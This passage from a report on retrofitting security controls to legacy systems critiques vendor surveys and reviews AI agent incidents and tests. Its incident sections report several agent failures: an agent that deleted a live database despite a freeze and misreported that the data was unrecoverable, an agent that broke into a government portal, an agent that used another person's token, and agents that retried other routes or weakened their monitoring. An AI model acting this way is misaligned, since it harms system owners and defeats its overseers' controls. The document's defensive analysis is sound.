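Surveys can include organisations that have not been audited or breached, so they could give an overview that breach reports can't. But their results depend on what one person at each organisation believes and chooses to report, and the sponsor is often a company that sells the controls the survey finds missing.

### Gartner's 63%

Gartner (2024), a research and advisory firm, announced that 63% of organisations worldwide had fully or partially implemented a zero trust strategy. This widely quoted figure comes from a late 2023 survey of 303 security leaders, all from organisations that had implemented such a strategy or were planning to.

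This choice of respondents makes the 63% hard to interpret. If it is a share of the 303, about 191 organisations had started, the other 112 were still planning, and the survey left out every organisation with no plans. If there were, for example, 97 of those for every 303 that Gartner surveyed, the share would be 191 out of 400, or 48%. Gartner may have calculated the 63% from a wider group before narrowing it down, but its announcement doesn't describe one.

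The coverage figures are more useful. Most organisations said their strategy would cover half or less of the environment and address a quarter or less of overall risk. Only 16% said theirs would cover 75% or more of the environment, and 11% expected less than 10%. Because these are expectations, coverage at the time was probably lower. "Environment" is also vague, so one respondent may have counted users and another servers.

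In Gartner's *Top 3 Recommendations From the 2024 State of Zero-Trust Adoption Survey* (2024), 65% of organisations implementing zero trust reported no failures, and the rest reported only minor delays. This may be because a company can fully implement a strategy that leaves out its mainframe. Google and the federal agencies had much more trouble, but they were trying to cover far more of their old systems.

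A year earlier, Gartner (2023) had estimated that less than 1% of large enterprises had a "mature and measurable" zero trust programme, and predicted that 10% would by 2026. Most of the difference between 1% and 63% must come from the definition, because few companies could have built a whole programme in a year. There doesn't seem to be a newer edition of the survey. iTnews' *State of Security 2026* (2026), a feature sponsored by several security companies, still uses the 63% but describes these organisations as having "begun implementing" zero trust, which is probably the fairest reading.

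### What counts as segmented

Estimates of segmentation adoption vary even more with the definition. Akamai's *Segmentation Impact Study* (2025) counts basic segmentation into broad zones separately from microsegmentation. Akamai, which sells microsegmentation software, hired the research firm Phronesis Partners to run the survey. Cisco, which sells network equipment, commissioned a similar survey from Vanson Bourne, described in *The Segmentation Report* (2025). Elisity, another microsegmentation company, paid the research firm Omdia to survey US healthcare and manufacturing companies and published the results in *90% of Organizations Are Falling Behind on Microsegmentation*.

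| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akamai | 1,200 worldwide | Basic network segmentation | 92% |
| Akamai | The same | Microsegmentation | 35% |
| Cisco | 1,000 in several regions | Both coarse and fine segmentation, fully implemented | 33% |
| Elisity | 334 already implementing or expanding microsegmentation | Microsegmentation that protects over 80% of critical systems | 9% |

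Only the last row measures coverage by system. The insurer could be counted in Akamai's 92% just by putting its guest Wi-Fi in a separate zone, even if every clerk's PC could still connect to the claims database.

Of the 352 people Omdia surveyed, 334 (95%) were implementing or expanding microsegmentation, far above Akamai's 35%. The industries differ, and "implementing" can include projects that have only just begun. In the same survey, only 24% counted microsegmentation among the zero trust measures they had deployed (Toll, 2026, *Elisity Commissioned Omdia Survey Reveals 90% of Organizations Falling Behind on Microsegmentation*). Measured adoption can therefore vary widely within the same group of companies, depending on the question.

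For Cisco's next survey, *The Segmentation Report 2026* (2026), 400 security practitioners at US companies each described one failed segmentation project and rated 12 possible causes, such as unclear goals, poor knowledge of what was on the network and fear of outages. In about half of the projects, a wide range of causes scored highly. That fits the long list of problems at Veterans Affairs, although some respondents may have rated every cause highly because they were still annoyed about the project. The survey also can't show how often segmentation fails, because it left out the projects that succeeded.

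### A forecast of the federal deadline

In February 2022, weeks after the White House set out its zero trust requirements, the research firm Market Connections asked 300 federal officials whether their agencies would meet them by the 2024 deadline. General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), a large government contractor, sponsored the survey. GDIT's *Agency Guide to Zero Trust Maturity* (2022) reports that 63% expected to meet the requirements by the deadline, including 14% who expected to finish early. Another 21% expected to meet most of the requirements on time.

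GAO found that by August 2026, only 5 of 22 civilian agencies (23%) had addressed all the guidance it selected. GAO judged agencies' plans, while the survey counted individuals' expectations, so the gap between 63% and 23% doesn't measure how wrong the forecast was.

Readers had reason to doubt the forecast from the start. Only 7% of respondents considered themselves experts in zero trust, and the requirements were new. Two-fifths worked for defence agencies, which later received a separate target date of 2027. GDIT also reported 63% of respondents as "two-thirds of agencies", so if 30 of the 300 respondents worked for one optimistic department, that department would be counted 30 times.

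The respondents were less optimistic about old systems. The most common challenge, chosen by 58%, was that "existing legacy infrastructures must be rebuilt/replaced". This wording combines a problem with one remedy, so an official who thought the agency could put a gateway in front of its mainframe had no obvious way to say so. GDIT quotes one of its directors as saying that agencies "can't bolt on zero trust" and must rebuild or replace systems, which is work that contractors do. The 58% figure is believable as a sign that old systems are an obstacle, but it is poor evidence that they all need replacing, since Google used small helper programs and a restricted VPN to get awkward programs working.

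### Federal agencies and AI

Market Connections ran another survey on federal zero trust in 2026, this time with the publisher GovExec. *Zero Trust at the Crossroads* (2026) dates the survey to May and advertises a presentation of the results by experts from Netskope, which sells cloud security products. Netskope may well have sponsored the survey, though the announcement doesn't name a sponsor.

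GovExec's *From Policy to Practice* surveyed 275 federal IT and security leaders. Almost all agreed that agencies should govern AI like any other identity within zero trust, but only 11% had fully integrated AI into their zero trust design. 24% had real visibility into what AI systems do through APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange requests, and 13% enforced security policy consistently across AI agents, apps, staff devices, cloud services and online software.

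That 13% includes only agencies that are consistent in all five areas. If two-thirds of agencies were consistent in each area, and the areas were independent, about 13% would be consistent in all five. The areas are surely related, so the real pattern is different. But an agency that controls its agents tightly and manages its old laptops poorly would fall outside the 13%, so we can't conclude that the other 87% fail to control their agents.

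The 11% figure is also hard to interpret. An agency can hardly have fully integrated AI into a zero trust design it has not finished, so the low figure may partly reflect unfinished work on zero trust, the older retrofit.

### Agents in production and the accounts they use

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, as reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*. Aembit, which sells access controls for software and agents, sponsored the survey, according to Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026).

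Only 15% of respondents said their organisations had no agents in production, meaning in real work and not just tests. The results in Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) also show how the agents log in:

- 52% of organisations use workload identities, which belong to a particular piece of software.
- 43% use shared service accounts.
- 31% let agents work under a person's identity.

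These figures add up to 126%, so some organisations use more than one approach. A company might give its newest agent its own identity and run an older one through a shared account. The 43% is a share of organisations, so the share of agents on shared accounts could be much higher or lower.

The Alliance's announcement claimed that 85% of organisations use agents in production, which follows from the 15% only if nobody answered "don't know". Still, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, got a similar result in its 2026 identity survey, where about three-quarters of organisations were already using agents, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. A single coding assistant in one department might be enough to count, so neither figure shows how much work agents do.

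Fewer organisations keep a current list of their agents. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, with the identity software company Strata Identity, 21% had a real-time inventory and 32% had records that were not real-time. Another 32% planned to build an inventory within a year, and 8% had none. Strata Identity concludes that nearly 80% of organisations with autonomous AI can't tell in real time what it is doing. But an inventory doesn't record what agents do, and a week-old list may be adequate for an organisation with three agents.

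Even a real-time inventory can be wrong. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. The announcement lists a press contact for Token Security, an identity security company that probably sponsored the survey. As with the federal device counts, a company that searched carefully would look worse than one that never searched. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 business leaders for the software company AvePoint, found that 21.1% couldn't account for unsanctioned agent activity. Some of the leaders who thought they could may be mistaken.

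ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people for the largest of these surveys, which had no security vendor behind it. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that only 12% said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one after a security incident. The questions covered AI in general, including chatbots as well as agents, and an auditor might not know the answer even when the operations team does. The 12% is still worrying, because stopping an agent in an old system involves several teams, and an untested plan may miss payments queued for the overnight run.

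### Sponsors and respondents

A company that sells a control benefits when its survey finds high interest, which suggests that competitors are buying, and low completion, which suggests that the reader has fallen behind. Elisity reports both, with 99% of organisations implementing or planning microsegmentation and 9% of those already implementing it protecting most of their critical systems. Because Elisity sets the threshold at 80%, a hospital that has protected three-quarters of its critical systems is counted among the 90% that are "falling behind". A sponsor can get a result like this without falsifying anything, by choosing the threshold and the headline.

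The wording around a figure can also change as people repeat it. Security Point Break writes that 68% of respondents to the January survey could not "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The sponsor's copy of the report and the Alliance's announcement drop the "very". If the survey offered an answer like "somewhat clearly", people who chose it now appear unable to tell the difference.

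Respondents probably bias the figures the other way, towards better coverage. They can do so honestly, because a survey records what an official believes, without asking to see the rules or the certificate as a good auditor would. If a survey had asked Veterans Affairs whether it isolates its medical devices, its officials would surely have said yes, and they still dispute the auditors' findings about what the isolation lets through. Before its breach, Equifax could have reported that it inspected traffic leaving its network.

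Researchers could combine surveys with audits. Suppose 60% of surveyed companies report that a control works, and auditors visit a random 50 of those companies and find it working at 35. A better estimate would be 42% (70% of 60%), assuming that no company wrongly answered no. This would cost more than a questionnaire alone, and fewer companies would agree to take part.

### Findings that hold up

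The best-supported finding is the gap between starting adoption and covering most systems. Surveys with different sponsors and definitions found it, and so did federal auditors and Google, who had no reason to exaggerate it. The exact size of the gap is much less certain. The differences between Gartner's 1% and its 63%, and between Cisco's 33% and Elisity's 9%, do not establish a trend.

The finding that many agents use shared accounts also seems sound. Respondents gain little by admitting to a bad practice, and the two surveys found similar rates: 35% in the one with Strata Identity and 43% in the one for Aembit. Both figures may be too high, because the sponsors sell a remedy and people with identity problems may be more likely to respond. But even if the true figure were half of 43%, more than a fifth of organisations would have agents whose actions are hard to distinguish from those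 of other software.

Claims about the benefits of a control are much weaker. Akamai reports that organisations with microsegmentation contain ransomware 21.4% faster on average. These organisations also tend to be larger, and those with a dedicated security operations centre are more likely to use microsegmentation on their applications. A company with staff monitoring its network overnight would probably contain an attack faster even without microsegmentation.

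## Incidents and tests involving AI agents in existing systems

Surveys suggest that many agents log in through accounts they share with other software, but they do not measure how often this leads to harm. Few organisations have described in detail how an agent, or a connection built for one, failed in an existing system. In these five cases, a company responsible for the agent or the system has given its own explanation.

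| Case | Access | Identity used | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit (July 2025) | Full control of a live database | The customer's own project | Agent error |
| Salesloft Drift (August 2025) | Many companies' sales and support records | The chat agent's own tokens | Outside attack |
| Amazon Web Services (December 2025) | Permission to delete a live environment | An engineer's role | Misconfigured access, and perhaps agent error |
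| ServiceNow (disclosed January 2026) | Anything the impersonated user could do | Another user's | Design flaw, with no known attack |
| Medicare statistics portal (June 2026) | Program files and settings on a server | None | Break-in by an agent that nobody had told to break in |

### Two agents that deleted live systems

Replit sells a service in which an agent writes and runs software for customers. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was using it to build an application and had told the agent to make no more changes. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives. It also reported that nobody could recover the data, but Lemkin restored it himself.

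Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged that this should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction to the model, and nothing in the system enforced it. The agent made the mistake, but the more basic weakness was the lack of separation between the development and production databases, since a programmer could have deleted the same data by accident. The database was also new, and Replit could add the separation for all its customers at once. The insurer may not even have a test copy of its claims database.

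In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had suffered a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent chose to delete an environment and rebuild it. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It said the same could have happened with any developer tool or with commands typed by hand. It also pointed out that the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region.

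Both accounts can be true, since the misconfigured role made the deletion possible and the agent's choice may have caused it. Amazon's reply doesn't rule out a fault in the agent, because many engineers have more access than they need and never delete anything important. But Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the deletion, whether a person or an agent attempted it. The company has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

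### Stolen tokens from a chat agent

Drift, a chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, answers potential customers on companies' websites. It connects to systems where those companies already keep their records, such as Salesforce. It used its own OAuth tokens to connect, so it had a separate identity, as the guidance on agents recommends.

According to Salesloft, intruders had been in its GitHub account since March 2025 and later got into Drift's cloud environment, where they stole the tokens (CyberScoop, *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*). Google's investigators found that the intruders used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to export large amounts of data, which they then searched for passwords and keys to other systems (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google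 knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Drift's AI model played no known part in the intrusion. The intruders used the tokens directly, so a check on the agent's tool calls would not have stopped them. Larsen and colleagues did not trace the problem to a flaw in the core Salesforce platform either. The weak point was the vendor's protection of its tokens, since anyone who held a token could use it. Tying each token to a cryptographic key would have made it harder to reuse, although intruders inside Drift's environment might have found the key too.

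Old data made the theft more serious. Cloudflare, which provides security and other services for websites, kept customer support cases in Salesforce, and some of them could contain access tokens that customers had sent in (Cloudflare, 2025). Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that Cloudflare searched the stolen data and found 104 of its own API tokens. Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. A company that connects an agent to years of old support cases may also be giving it credentials that customers shared in them.

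Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the theft began. Salesloft initially believed only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the intruders had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft could replace the keys it managed centrally, but customers who managed their own had to revoke them at each connected service. CyberScoop reports that Salesloft had segmented its main platform from Drift, and investigators confirmed that the intruders had not compromised the main platform.

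### A chatbot interface that gained new powers

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle IT requests and other internal work. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, has an interface that lets staff use it from programs such as Slack. TechInformed reports that the interface used a shared secret to verify that a message came from an approved program. ServiceNow later connected its newer AI agents to this chatbot.

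The ServiceNow vulnerability made it possible to impersonate users. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026), an attacker might have needed only a user's email address and basic information about the company's domain, with no password or MFA. ServiceNow confirmed in an advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that an outsider could have done anything the impersonated user was allowed to do.

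Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported the flaw in October 2025, and ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October. Customers who run their own copies had to install the fix themselves. ServiceNow found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before it published the advisory in January, and the flaw's entry in the GCVE vulnerability database lists no exploitation either.

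The main fault was a weak login, so "AI-driven" is a poor description of this vulnerability. ThaiCERT repeats researchers' description of it as the most severe of that kind ever discovered. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), lists every version of the chatbot interface before the fix as affected, but only certain versions of the AI agents. The weak login may therefore be older than the agents, though companies sometimes list all earlier versions without testing each one.

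The agents made the weak login more dangerous. Costello showed that an attacker could get a built-in agent to create a new administrator account. GCVE classifies the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which fits the agent's part in the problem. An owner who connects an agent to an old interface therefore needs to recheck the interface's login, even if it seemed adequate when the chatbot could only start a few fixed workflows.

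### The Medicare portal

An AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian Medicare portal run by Services Australia. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the break-in to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, or deleted anything.

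In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and accepts that its models accessed government websites in unauthorised ways. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and gives agents saved copies of web pages instead. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have detected the break-in and alerted staff. The block is the stronger safeguard, because monitoring that detects a known incident may still miss a different one.

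A human attacker could also have used the portal's flaw, but OpenAI's missing limit put many more systems at risk, since an agent with live internet access could reach any public website with a similar flaw. To prevent the break-in, Services Australia would have had to fix the portal, put a check in front of it or take it offline. A gateway around its own agents wouldn't have prevented it.

Days after the breach became public, the Australian government ordered departments to retire old systems faster, starting with the more important ones, according to The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026). The order may well be sensible, but it doesn't establish that the portal's age caused the flaw, since new websites can have similar flaws.

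OpenAI and Services Australia were both slow to detect the incident. Information Age reports that OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The agency's staff noticed the email about a day and a half later and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw.

### Agents that try another route

Partial safeguard coverage protects much less against an agent that tries another route after being blocked, and there is now some evidence that agents do this.

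The agent in the Medicare case first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and turned to Medicare when that failed. OpenAI considers the first attempt consistent with public access, so the agent may not have faced much of a barrier there. But Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI's agents also breached the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health, and tried unsuccessfully to breach the US Department of Education's website. Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations.

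Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an agent that staff had asked to do a task on GitHub, where it wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, the agent looked for an access token, found one that belonged to somebody else and used it. The incident closely resembles NIST's warning about agents and orphaned credentials. The token was valid, so GitHub would have had no reason to refuse the request.

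In October 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that agents had weakened their own monitoring.

These cases don't show how often such incidents happen. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age, but many of those runs may have had no way to reach an outside system. The agent in the Medicare case also lacked the safeguards of a public product. Even so, a system owner estimating the risk from one agent should allow for several attempts after a refusal.

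### Tests of permissions and tool checks

Researchers have tested whether limits outside the model can stop harmful actions without blocking too much useful work. Many use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 97 simulated office tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. In one task the agent must pay a bill stored in a file, much like the insurer's agent. The researchers plant instructions in the data the agent reads and record whether it carries them out.

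Under the simplest limit, the model picks the tools it needs for the task before the agent reads any outside data, and the harness withholds the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from about 58% to 7%. The agent completed around 70% of ordinary tasks with or without the limit. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs the payment tool, and an attacker can use the same tool to send the money elsewhere.

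*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the details of each call as well as the tool's name. A rule might allow payments only to listed recipients. On AgentDojo, rules like this cut the attack success rate from about 40% to roughly 2% or less, with little loss of useful work. The researchers could write good rules because they knew the tasks in advance, whereas the insurer would have to write its rules before seeing the invoices.

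*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, describes a stricter design. The system turns the user's request into a fixed plan before reading any untrusted data, then tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before each tool call. The agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection and 84% without it, so it lost about one in 12 of the tasks it could otherwise do. That loss seems acceptable for an agent that makes payments, but perhaps not for one that searches a staff handbook.

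Testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero. Those defences mainly relied on prompts, extra training or models that filter text. Fixed permissions should hold up better, because manipulating the model doesn't give it access to a tool the harness withholds, but a determined attacker could still look for a gap in the rules.

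These tests also cover only attacks through planted instructions. They don't measure how often an agent that isn't under attack deletes the wrong database or looks for somebody else's token. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy and colleagues, 2024) measures something closer to this. It gives agents 222 tasks in business web applications, along with rules such as asking the user before deleting something. On average, the three agents tested followed all the rules in fewer than two-thirds of the tasks they completed. The agents received the rules only as instructions. Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but the result is a good reason to enforce important rules outside the model.

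### How far the tests resemble an old system

AgentDojo's tools have clear names and exact inputs, and every action the agent takes goes through the harness. The insurer would have a similar setup only after building wrappers for its database and mainframe and closing the other routes. ST-WebAgentBench uses real business software, including a customer-records system, but these are modern web applications. None of these tests includes a terminal screen, a shared service account or a forgotten quarterly job.

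The tests therefore measure how well a check works when every request passes through it. Suppose a check stops 98% of the harmful requests that pass through it, but 30% of harmful requests reach the old system by a route without the check. It would then stop only about 69% of all harmful requests. The loss of useful work could also be larger than in the tests, because the owner of an old system may block a legitimate action that no test task included.

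A more useful experiment would put agents in a copy of an old system, including its shared accounts and alternative access routes, and count how many harmful actions and legitimate tasks each control stopped. The experiment would be expensive, and a company might not want to publish the results.

### Why five cases cannot give a rate

Organisations can publish only the incidents they discover, and they may have reasons not to disclose them. According to The Queenslander, the Australian Signals Directorate found in November 2025 that only 35% of government bodies had reported at least half of their cybersecurity incidents to it the previous year. Incidents involving agents could be even harder to count. If an agent changes a claim through an insurer's shared service account, the insurer may record a data error without learning that an agent caused it.

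The five cases can't show whether agents cause more harm than employees or conventional programs, or whether attacks are more common than agent errors. They do show that each kind of failure can happen and that different kinds need different remedies. Separating test data from live data would have protected Lemkin from an agent's mistake, but it would not have helped Drift's customers.

In all five cases, somebody had more access than they should have had. This suggests that excess access may contribute to such incidents, but, as with the earlier breaches, the cases do not include organisations where equally broad permissions did no harm.

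The cases also contain little direct evidence about the oldest systems. Only the ServiceNow case clearly involved an older interface joined to new agents, and none involved a mainframe. Organisations may not have connected many agents to mainframes yet, or they may be unable to tell from their logs whether an agent or the clerk whose login it uses took an action.

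## Does the record of past retrofits apply to AI agents?

Zero trust, MFA and segmentation all took years to add to old systems, and all of them left gaps. The argument that agent controls will go the same way has five steps:

1. Agent controls need the same groundwork as the earlier retrofits: an inventory, an identity for whatever makes a request, and enforcement points.
2. In the earlier retrofits, that groundwork took years and stayed incomplete.
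3. Organisations are deploying agents faster than they can lay the groundwork.
4. Agents will therefore work under partial controls for years.
5. Organisations should therefore limit agents to the routes that controls cover.

The recommendation at the end also assumes that using an agent on an uncovered route is worse than leaving the work to a person. This is plausible for payments, but much less so for looking up a garage's opening hours.

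### Agents as new arrivals

Google had to keep its staff working while it removed access they already used. The insurer's invoice agent has no access yet, so the insurer can start by blocking everything and then open one route at a time without breaking anything. The inventory can also start small. To let the agent read one mailbox, the insurer has to know what else the agent could reach from its sandbox, but it doesn't need a list of every program that uses the mainframe.

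This is probably the best reason to expect agent controls to go better than the earlier retrofits, but it applies only if the agent has its own login. An agent that runs on a clerk's PC under the clerk's login starts with access to everything the clerk can reach. In one survey, 31% of organisations let agents work under a person's identity. To restrict the clerk's agent, the insurer has to take away access that somebody already uses, as Google did.

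The advantage also fades once the claims department relies on the agent, because cutting off one of its access routes will then interrupt work. Denying access by default is therefore least disruptive before the first agent starts.

### Extra logins and controls in the harness

Retrofitting MFA takes longer partly because staff dislike the prompts and lose their phones. On modern systems, this cause of delay doesn't apply to AI agents, because a program can fetch a new credential every five minutes. This helps less with old systems that accept only a name and a password, from people and programs alike.

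The person waiting for the agent's work can still lose patience. Anthropic's coding agent normally asked permission before running commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools.

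Vendors can help because many customers use the same harness. Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that checks each tool call and blocks calls that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans, and it began the change a week later. One customer, Garner Health, made it the default for all 550 employees through a central setting. By comparison, Microsoft took more than three years to retire most password-only logins from its email service.

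The classifier also seems fairly effective. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it with planted instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. But the testers had tuned those attacks to an older Claude model, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do by adapting to auto mode. Apollo Research separately tested the classifier with attacks designed to find its weak points. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

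Like a gateway, a control in the harness covers only the requests that pass through it, so it has no effect on another vendor's agent. It also can't detect that a claim closed last month unless somebody supplies that information. Vendors can therefore shorten the work on the agent side, but the insurer still has to deal with the database and the mainframe.

### AI-assisted modernisation

AI might also speed up the retrofit. Much of the delay in earlier projects came from old programs that hardly anyone understood, and AI models can now read such programs quickly.

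*Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes a project by the French AI company Mistral for a European energy operator. The operator wanted to move a simulator from Fortran 77 to C++, a newer language. The simulator had 40,000 lines of code, no tests and no central documentation. Mistral's engineers first built a way to record values from inside the old program and check that the new one produced the same numbers. Over a hundred agents then documented the old code, starting with the routines that call no other routines.

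The translation took three attempts. At first each agent converted one routine by itself, and after a week the new code worked but kept the old program's awkward structure. Giving the agents separate roles, such as coder and tester, improved the code, but the agents got stuck on bugs with nobody there to help. On the third attempt, Mistral had a person run the agents, one module at a time.

Even if the insurer builds a wrapper instead of replacing the mainframe, it has to find the rules that the wrapper must respect, and it could use the same method to do so. Cognition (2026), which sells a coding agent called Devin, reports that Devin worked out that a recovery routine in one program was there to prevent duplicate transactions after an interruption. A wrapper whose author didn't know about such a rule might resend a payment after a lost connection and pay a garage twice.

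OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* reports that the company's latest models are better at building and migrating software in COBOL and similar languages. One of the company's new tests checks whether a model can move a COBOL program to another language without changing what the program does. OpenAI says this is difficult in practice because documentation is incomplete, the original developers have left, and important business rules may exist only in the code.

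These companies sell the tools and chose which projects to describe. Gartner is much less optimistic. *Overestimating GenAI will see mainframe exit projects fail* (Davison, 2026) reports Gartner's forecast that over 70% of the mainframe exit projects begun in 2026 will miss their intended benefits because companies overestimate generative AI tools. The forecast is from June, and models have improved since. It also concerns leaving the mainframe entirely, which is a far bigger job than documenting it and putting a wrapper in front of it.

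AI could make the new parts of a retrofit more reliable too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. A computer can check every step of such a proof, but writing one used to take experts years. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that each of 239 test programs built from the libraries will finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 MB, in a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor.

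Few company servers use RISC-V. But a week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more common. Proofs like these would be valuable for the insurer's gateway and credential broker, because an attacker who took over either could misuse every connection it handles.

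A wrapper that never crashes can still pay the wrong garage. To prove that it pays only valid invoices, someone has to define exactly what a valid invoice is. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing such definitions and modelling the system become the bottleneck. They work for a verification company, but their point applies to the insurer, since some of its rules are in old code and others are known only to a few clerks.

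Some delays also have little to do with writing code. A job that runs quarterly appears in the logs only once a quarter, however quickly an AI model can read them. Veterans Affairs and its auditors still disagree about which connections to medical devices are acceptable, and Google needed senior managers to decide who would support some of its software. AI may well cut the engineering from years to months, but it probably won't shorten these delays nearly as much.

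### Approval fatigue

Organisations often plan to fill gaps in their controls by having a person approve the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

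Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943, or 89.6%.

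Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. A clerk who has to answer for a missing payment may read more carefully. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse as the session went on. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

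Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used each for different work.

People seem to pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want something else rather than because it is dangerous, but they have evidently read it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineer Kai Zhou's prototype, which used a small model to approve routine actions (about 90% of the total) and sent sensitive ones to a person.

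Suppose the insurer's agent processes 300 invoices a day and makes 12 tool calls for each. A clerk who had to approve every call would get 3,600 requests a day. If only payments to new payees and payments above the repair estimate needed approval, the clerk might get 15 requests a day, few enough to check against the documents.

### Retries and speed

Partial coverage can also be less useful for agents than it was for employees. When one of Anthropic's own agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to end processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode stopped both. An employee could make either mistake, but would probably take longer to make the second by hand.

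Newer models aren't necessarily better at staying within what the user intended. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond it in coding tasks, although the rates were low for both.

Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking a person for approval after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. This limit would be worth copying. Suppose an agent faces 200 independent routes, each with a 99% chance of being blocked. If it has to stop after three refusals, its chance of finding an open route is about 3%, compared with 87% if it can try them all. The insurer would have to count refusals by the gateway, the broker and the old systems together. Otherwise, one refusal from each would look like three unrelated mistakes.

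### The speed of deployment

The surveys support the claim that organisations are deploying agents faster than they are preparing for them, since far more have agents in production than keep a real-time inventory of them. But there is little evidence yet of agents working in old claims databases or mainframes.

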